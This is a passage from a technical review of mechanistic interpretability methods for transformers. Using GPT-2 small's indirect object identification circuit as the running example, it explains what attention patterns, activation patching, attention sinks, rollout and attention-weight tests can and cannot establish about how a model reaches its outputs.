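# What attention patterns, activation patching and automated explanations can show about how neural networks work

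## Transformers, the three kinds of evidence and the claims drawn from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network carry which information, and how each part uses it to produce the network's outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Most of the research concerns language models built as transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and the systems that followed it. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts text well, but nobody writes down the procedure it learns. Researchers can inspect every number in the model, but they have to work out what the numbers do. Much of their evidence comes from attention patterns, from experiments that replace internal activations, and from descriptions written by another model.

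### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token and its position in the text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing and the layers exchange information only through it. Because the outputs add up, a researcher can isolate one part's contribution and remove or replace it. A vector that some part of the network computes on a given input is called an activation.

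Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, the model in most of the examples below, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector. To find out how much position *i* draws on an earlier position *j*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*. A function called softmax then turns these scores into attention weights: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and passes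 the sum through an output matrix W_O:

output at *i* = W_O (A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_ii v_i)

Here A_ij is the attention weight from *i* to *j*, and v_j is the value vector at *j*. As Elhage and colleagues point out, queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and the value and output matrices separately determine what it writes. A display of attention weights shows only where the head reads from.

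Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the position's vector by one matrix, apply a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding, so researchers can calculate a single head's exact contribution to a logit only if they fix the scale first.

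### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, which occurs twice. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

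The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It cancels anything that raises both logits equally. A difference of *d* means that the model gives "Mary" *e* to the power *d* times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name had an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

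The task is easy for newer models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports 99.9% accuracy and a logit difference of 5.26 for EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its value for research lies in the simple procedure that solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to seven roles in carrying out this procedure. The main steps fall to these:

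- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads, chiefly 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, also work at the final word. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

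### Three ways of gathering evidence

An attention pattern is the full set of attention weights that one head produces on one prompt. The researcher runs the model once without changing it and records the weights, often as a grid with a row for each reading position. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, regard such displays as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test with interventions.

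Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. The researcher records the output of a component, such as head 9.9, on one prompt, then runs the model on the other prompt with the recorded output in place of the component's own. The resulting change in the logit difference is the patching effect.

In automated explanation, a language model does the interpreting. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used a common version of this method on the signals that pass between attention heads. A program collected the text passages in which a signal was strongest, and a language model proposed a short description of them. A language model judge then checked the description against a mixture of those passages and random ones. Other researchers train a model, called a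 verbaliser, to describe a single activation in words, or let an agent choose the experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads attention patterns and runs patching experiments before it writes its description. Its explanations therefore inherit the weaknesses of both methods.

### Four kinds of claim about one head

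A paper may make any of the following claims about head 9.9, sometimes within a single paragraph.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | "At the final word, head 9.9 attends to Mary." | Attention weights on a stated set of prompts |
| Effect of an intervention | "Replacing the output of head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by x." | A patching experiment with a stated corruption and metric |
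| Mechanism | "Head 9.9 copies the name that was not repeated." | Tests of what the head writes and of what directs its attention |
| General claim | "Language models solve this task with heads that copy the unrepeated name." | The same tests on other prompts and other models |

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces software for such experiments, repeats much of the original work on GPT-2 small. For the association, it reports average attention weights from the final word to the right name of 0.812 for head 9.9, 0.742 for head 9.6 and 0.460 for head 10.0. Their mean is 0.67, compared with the 0.59 that Wang and colleagues reported. An average attention weight depends on the prompts used, so the two figures can differ without either being wrong.

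Bayat Makou and colleagues measured each head's effect by replacing its output at the final word with its output on a corrupted prompt. They expressed the resulting change in logit difference as a percentage of the clean value, so a fall from 3.5 to 2.8 would count as −20%. The three name movers had the three strongest negative effects. The size of such an effect, the x in the example, depends on how the prompt is corrupted and which metric is used, and so does whether the effect stands out at all. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted IOI prompts either by exchanging words for similar ones or by adding random noise to the embeddings, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. With exchanged words, they detected head 9.9 on every metric they tried. With noise, they detected it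 using the logit difference but missed it using the probability of the right answer or the shift in the whole output distribution.

The two halves of the mechanism claim rest on different experiments. To test whether each name mover copies, Wang and colleagues computed what it would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained 96% to 100% in a similar test. They add the fair caution that this result shows a tendency to copy but does not establish that the head copied the answer during the original run.

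The other half, "the name that was not repeated", is a claim about the heads that steer head 9.9. Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles and patched them into the original sentences. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers now attended to "John" and copied it. So a name mover copies whichever name its query picks out, and upstream heads determine which name that is. In the replication, patching the link from the S-Inhibition heads to the name movers' queries lowered the logit difference for heads 9.9 and 10.0 but raised it slightly for 9.6, so this part of the account held for two of the three heads.

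A head can be dispensable even when its mechanism has been correctly identified. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name mover heads with averages, the logit difference rose from 3.484 to 3.520. Wang and colleagues had found that it dropped by only 5%, because other heads take over the copying.

Some general claims have held up better than others. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not increase errors. The failure supports the proposed mechanism, which depends on detecting the repeated name, but also shows that the mechanism can't reliably handle some sentences.

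Comparing circuits across models first requires deciding which heads count as the same, since the number 9.9 has no meaning outside GPT-2 small. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to one in another. The evidence on whether the IOI circuit generalizes is mixed. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and found heads that affected the output directly without attending to the names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, followed the original procedure more fully on GPT-2 medium and reported the same circuit as in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues traced prompts one at a time and found that even a single model has several circuits for the task. The circuit varied with the order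 of the names in GPT-2 small and with smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. When they varied the language of the prompt, the heads involved were largely the same, but the signals between them often differed.

A head's label can also be broader than the evidence supports. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it gave the previous token the largest attention weight in only 42% of cases.

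### Pearl's hierarchy and what each method can support

In *Position*, a paper on what interpretability claims need in order to generalise, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl divides causal questions into three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

The lowest rung is association, which means that knowing the activation h improves a prediction of the output y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Attention patterns and model-written labels both belong here. If a label predicts when a feature will be active on new text, that is evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't establish what the feature causes.

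Activation patching belongs to the middle rung, intervention, written p(y | do(h := h′)), where the experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value h′. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a successful patch of head 9.6 supports the claim that intervening on this head changes the model's behaviour on IOI under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the head is *the* mechanism, since other routes may exist, or that the effect extends to other prompts.

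Counterfactuals are at the top. They concern what the model would have produced for the same prompt, given the output it actually produced, if h had been different. In Pearl's three-step method, the researcher infers the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, changes one variable, and computes the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because it comes without a structural model, an explicit account of which variables depend on which.

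This last argument is open to dispute. Hidden factors are the difficulty in medicine because no doctor can both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. But a transformer's logits follow from its prompt and parameters, and a researcher can rerun the identical prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide is an open question. In any case, researchers must still choose what to hold fixed. After replacing the output of head 9.9, a researcher may let later heads respond to the change or freeze them at their original values. The two procedures can give different numbers, so "what would have happened without head 9.9" has no definite answer until someone chooses between them.

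Associations and intervention effects match the first two rungs directly. Joshi and colleagues place much mechanistic language, such as "computes", "encodes" or "the circuit", on the third rung, because it suggests that a part is necessary or that no other explanation fits. General claims depend on whether an effect measured in one setting carries over to another, which is called transportability in causal inference. Evidence can also be insufficient to settle a claim on its own rung. If two different sets of heads would produce the same patching results, researchers can't use those results to tell which set is right. In technical terms, the answer is not identified.

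Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method in 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording stood on a higher rung than the method, and in 12.4% it stood two rungs higher. These figures are rough, partly because language models classified the claims, and seven of the models agreed only moderately (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The coding rules also put "encodes" on the top rung even where authors use the word loosely. Reclassifying the claims whose gap rested only on such conventional phrases lowered the share from 53.5% to 47%. About half of the claims therefore suggest more than the experiments justify, but this doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong.

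### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can also convince its readers without accurately describing the model. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for this distinction, and it credits the terms to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter.

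When GPT-2 small answers "Mary", an explanation based on repeated names fits the experiments better than the explanation that people rarely hand drinks to themselves. Most readers would accept the second explanation, which is more natural. But it applies equally well when the prompt mentions Mary twice, and the model errs on almost a quarter of those sentences.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that never took place. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random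 content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides.

They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Faithfulness can't be measured directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

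The problem is more serious for descriptions written by language models, because these models are trained to produce fluent text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method in which one model describes an activation and a second model reconstructs the activation from the description. A description saying that the model being studied is deciding to soften bad news may sound right but be false. Conversely, the first model could write in a code that the second model decodes perfectly but no human can read.

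Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" differently, to mean how much of a behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. A circuit can score well on this measure even if the explanation of what its heads do is wrong.

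## Reading an attention pattern: what the weights measure

What a head copies from a position depends on the value vector there as well as on the attention weight. Because W_O acts linearly, the head's output splits into one term per position:

output at *i* = A_i1 u_1 + A_i2 u_2 + … + A_ii u_i, where u_j = W_O v_j

Position *j* contributes the vector A_ij u_j, whose length, or norm, is the weight A_ij times the norm of u_j. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose vector has norm 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 to a position whose vector has norm 5. The first position contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5. The first looks nine times as important on a display of attention weights, but the second's contribution is more than five times as long.

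### Weighting attention by the norm

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed reporting the norm of A_ij u_j instead of the weight alone. They tested this on BERT, a transformer that reads a passage in both directions at once, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the norm of u_j varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

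Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the separator tokens that mark the end of each paragraph. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors these weights multiply are short, which largely offsets the weights. For separator tokens, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, on a scale where −1 means that the two run in exactly opposite orders. For ordinary words it was −0.06. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights were hardly related to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore gives common words less influence, which a display of weights doesn't show.

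The same researchers tested both measures on a German-to-English translation model they had trained. They paired each English word with the German word that had the highest weight or the largest norm, then compared the pairs with human word alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. At each step the model reads one English word and predicts the next, and the researchers got the figures for weights and norms by matching each attention row to the word being read. When they matched each row to the word being predicted instead, the best error rate with weights rose to 47.7%, a larger difference than the one between weights and norms.

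A norm measures the length of a contribution but not its direction, so two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions. In the IOI task, a head may add a long vector at right angles to the direction that separates "Mary" from "John", which leaves the logit difference unchanged unless later layers act on it. Norm-weighted attention therefore gives a more accurate measure of how much each token contributes to one head's output, but it doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that output.

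### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it can't assign zero to every position when none holds anything useful. It can still write almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. This is the usual explanation of attention sinks, which are positions, often the first token, that receive a lot of attention from many other positions but carry little information for the task.

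Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that a head which silences itself by means of a sink needs a short vector there. Let the sink receive a weight of at least 1 − ε, let no position have a vector longer than V, and let the head's whole output be no longer than δ. The other positions together contribute at most εV, so the sink's contribution can't be longer than δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

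‖u_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink's weight is 0.95, the other value vectors are no longer than 2, and the output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. The head developed a sink whose value norm approached zero.

Sinks in trained language models often fit this account. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) cites Gu and colleagues, who measured small value vectors at tokens with little meaning, such as the token that opens every text. The short value vectors at BERT's separator tokens are also consistent with this account.

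But a sink can also have a value vector of ordinary length. Every position that attends to it then receives much the same vector. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcast. They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, an image model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value norms below a fifth of the usual size, while many in the deeper layers had normal value norms. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in an attention grid, so you need the value vectors to tell them apart.

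Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured the difference in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The researchers counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its even share of the question's attention to the image and lay outside the object that the question was about. In each model they examined the layer where sinks were strongest, and divided the length of the sinks' combined contribution by the length of the head's full output. They did the same for the "text sink", the text token that receives the most attention from the question. Seven of their ten models had substantial image sinks:

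| Model | Image sinks: share of in-image attention | Image sinks: contribution relative to output | Text sink: contribution relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

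In the first four models, image sinks took 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but supplied only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output's length. Subtracting their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In the three Gemma-4 models, the sinks supplied most of the output. The ratio of their contribution's length to the output's length can exceed 1 because other contributions partly cancel theirs. In most Gemma-4 layers, tokens can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and in these tests the text sink was too far back for the question's tokens to attend to it. Image tokens acted as sinks instead, but their value vectors were of ordinary size.

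The last column of the table shows that sinks aren't always negligible, even in the first four models. The text sink also has a short value vector, but it received roughly half to three quarters of the question's attention, and its contribution was 0.38 to 0.66 times as long as the output. An analyst therefore has to multiply weight by norm before dismissing a sink.

Sinks also make attention maps a poor guide to where a vision-language model finds its answer. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where sinks were strongest, the most-attended image token never fell on the relevant object, while in the model's best layer it did for 80% of the images. Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks were largely the same tokens when they replaced the question with a generic prompt. An analyst can run this check on any model, since a bright spot that stays in place when the question changes was not produced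 by the question.

Some sinks may carry useful information about the output. Binkowski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from four language models by how much attention the strongest sinks received. The classifier used only attention weights, yet it relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors. The researchers point out that this correlation doesn't establish that the sinks cause the errors.

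### Different weights with the same output

Some differences between attention patterns have no effect on a head's output. For example, if a head has one-dimensional value vectors and three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 give an output of 0.80. Weights of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35 give the same output, because the change in weights, (0.05, −0.10, 0.05), adds nothing to it.

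Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens whenever a text is sufficiently longer than the value vectors. Let A be the matrix of attention weights, with one row for each reading position, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors u_j. The head's outputs are then the rows of AT. With 512 tokens, T has 512 rows. Each row comes from a value vector of only 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows can be linearly independent, and the rank of T is at most 64. Adding a vector n to a row of weights leaves the output unchanged exactly when nT = 0. All such vectors form the left null space of T, which has dimension

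512 − rank(T) ≥ 512 − 64 = 448

The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of n must sum to 0. This extra condition leaves at least 447 dimensions. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output, so the output does not identify the weights.

The problem usually doesn't arise with short prompts. GPT-2 small's heads also have 64 value dimensions, but the IOI sentence has only about 15 tokens. Unless the tokens' value vectors are linearly dependent, only one set of weights gives the observed output.

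A researcher can of course record the weights directly instead of inferring them from the output. The practical consequence is that part of a recorded row may have no effect. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing this part and called the remainder effective attention:

A_eff = A − (projection of A onto the left null space of T)

In the three-position example, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.16, 0.32), which again gives 0.80. The reduced weights no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative. When the researchers applied the method to BERT, the high average weight on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared.

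Effective attention and norm-weighted attention thus agree about the separators, but Kobayashi and colleagues point out two differences. When a text has no more tokens than value dimensions, effective attention normally equals the raw weights, so a sink with a tiny but non-zero value vector keeps its full weight. Effective attention also removes only what cancels exactly and does not account for the lengths of the remaining vectors.

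Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head could never produce most of the alternative weights. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, which usually also have 64 dimensions, so its score matrix has rank at most 64. To test whether the alternatives respect this limit, they trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices that gave the same output as the original. Every alternative would have required a score matrix of too high a rank.

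The experiment makes such alternatives look rare but can't exclude them, since constructing weights at random would easily miss a few special cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues still describe the weights as prone to non-uniqueness. Their objection also concerns only whether the head could have produced different weights, and the null-space part of the weights it did produce still adds nothing to the output.

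In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) accept that weights are not unique but dispute effective attention as the remedy. They argue that it is no longer attention in the usual sense, because its weights can be negative and a negative number can't be a share of attention. Their own version, "efficient attention", removes only those null-space components whose entries sum to zero, so the result still sums to 1. It can still contain negative weights, despite their mistaken proof that it never does. With the values 0, 1 and 2, for example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Their experiments used recurrent and simple feed-forward classifiers with an attention layer, so they provide no direct evidence about transformers.

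### Positions and tokens in later layers

The rows and columns of an attention grid are usually labeled with the words of the prompt. These labels can be misleading from the second layer on, because earlier heads have already copied information between positions. The activation at a position then combines information about the original token with information from other positions.

In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-Inhibition heads attend from the final word to the second "John" and use the signal that the duplicate-token heads left there. The attention pattern would look the same if the S-Inhibition heads copied the name itself.

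Brunner and colleagues examined how far this mixing goes in BERT. They trained a linear map to recover the original token from the activation at its position, and it mostly succeeded, though less reliably in later layers. They then used gradients, which measure how a small change in each input token would change an activation, to estimate how much each token contributed. A token's contribution to its own position shrank with depth but usually remained larger than any other token's. Much of the rest came from nearby words. An activation in a late layer is therefore still related to the token at its position, but too loosely to support a statement such as "this head reads the word *store*".

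### Tracing attention back to the input with rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to account for this mixing. The method first averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer. It then allows for the residual stream, which carries each position's own activation forward, by averaging the result with the identity matrix I:

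Ã = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Finally, it multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. The entry for a late position and an input token is the product of the weights along each path between them, summed over all paths.

In the first layer of a two-layer example, the second "John" gives a weight of 0.8 to the first "John" and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, "to" gives 0.6 to the second "John" and 0.4 to itself. The correction for the residual stream halves the weights between different tokens, to 0.4 and 0.3. Rollout therefore assigns the first "John" 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the result at "to", even though "to" never attends to it directly.

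Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, given a beginning such as "the key to the cabinets". To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing has occurred, reached 0.69, as one would expect if mixing were the main reason raw weights in later layers correlated so weakly.

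The improvement was much smaller in a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on judging the sentiment of sentences. The correlations with gradient-based scores were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The correlation was only 0.14 for attention flow, another method they tried, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum that could pass through them.

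Rollout corrects one problem but keeps most of the others. It leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the MLP layers, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) explain in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. It therefore counts a sink's full attention weight even when the sink's value vector is near zero. Averaging the heads also hides any differences in what they do, and the method assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream at every layer and position.

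Rollout also does not depend on which answer the researcher wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation for image classifiers, where the scores are the same whichever class has the highest logit. On the IOI prompt, rollout would give each word the same score whether the researcher wanted to explain "Mary" or "John".

Models that generate text pose a further difficulty for rollout, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema, who developed rollout on models without this restriction, warned that it would favour early tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If every other position gives the first token half of its attention, as happens with a strong sink, then after the residual correction a quarter of the remaining credit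 moves to the first token in each layer. After 12 layers, only about 3% (0.75^12) is left for all the other tokens.

They recommended correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to. *AtMan*, a 2023 paper on a rival method, reports a different distortion when rollout is applied to a generative model that also handles images. Large artefacts appear at the last two image patches, and the researchers tentatively attribute them to the same restriction on attention.

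Even without the restriction, repeated multiplication tends to make the rows of the rollout matrix more alike, so that every position appears to draw on the same inputs. If two positions split their weight 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.7 in one layer, a second identical layer brings the splits to 0.58 to 0.42 and 0.42 to 0.58. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became more alike with depth in transformers trained to predict age from blood chemistry. They caution that this similarity alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything, since the multiplication can produce it.

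### What an analyst may write

Attention weights show where a head put its weight on a particular set of prompts. For head 9.9, an analyst could write: "On the IOI prompts tested, head 9.9 gave an average weight of 0.81 from the final position to the position of the indirect object." The example says "the position of" because the weights don't show what information the head read from that position. If the analyst also has the value vectors, they can report the length of the vector that position contributed and compare it with those from other positions. Neither statement establishes that the model's answer depended on the attention. Researchers have disputed that question since 2019, and answering it requires interventions.

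The report should also state how the analyst found the head. If someone searches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for one that attends to the right name, the best match on a handful of prompts may be partly due to chance, and new prompts are a fairer test. The report should mention any averaging over heads or layers too, since averaging can hide the head that matters.

Finally, analysts should report how they handled sinks. Removing the first token makes many displays easier to read, but rescaling the remaining weights makes them look larger. If a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "Mary" and 0.02 to "John", removing the first token and rescaling raises the weight on "Mary" to 0.80. A reader who sees only the 0.80 would conclude that the head attends mainly to "Mary", when 0.92 of its weight is on other tokens.

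## Testing whether attention accounts for a prediction

To claim that a model answered "Mary" because a head attended to "Mary", an analyst has to change something and compare the effect with the attention weights. Researchers worked out most of the tests in 2019, on text classifiers much simpler than GPT-2. In these classifiers, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted sum of the vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction. These classifiers seem a favourable case for reading weights as explanations because everything the final layer received about the text passed through one set of weights, although the recurrent network had already mixed information between words.

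### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients of the output, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other, called leave-one-out, was based on how much the output changed when each word was deleted in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

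On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.30. Across all the datasets, the average for gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the average for gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across the datasets. They suspected that agreement was lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information between words.

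A low correlation between attention and the other two measures, gradients and leave-one-out, could also mean that those measures are poor. Jain and Wallace concede that neither is a ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a long text add noise to any ranking. But gradients and leave-one-out generally correlated more strongly with each other than attention did with either, which noise alone would not explain.

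### Removing what the model attends to most

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, intervened on the attention layer. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. In their main models, the attention layer weighted whole sentences, and the task was to sort reviews by rating or questions by topic. Removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision in 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, compared with roughly 2% to 5% for a random sentence. Most decisions stayed the same even without the most-attended sentence, partly because documents repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences.

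Because an input can repeat the same information, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed information across words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

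### Keeping the text and changing the weights

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and replaced the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In many texts the output barely changed, even where one word had originally held most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

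Hospital records in which a classifier had found evidence of diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed these predictions a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are enough to determine the diagnosis. The result fits later work, cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which argues that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

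### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative attention weights. A classifier computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so a search can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

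Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to retrain the classifier with equal attention weights on every word. If it performs as well, the learned weights can't be essential to the task. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, so they did not use either as a test case in the debate over whether attention explains predictions.

For the second test, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but widely on hospital records without signs of diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found in those records less remarkable.

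In the third test, a diagnostic, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights from a trained recurrent classifier. They then trained a simple network that processed each word separately and used those weights to combine the words.

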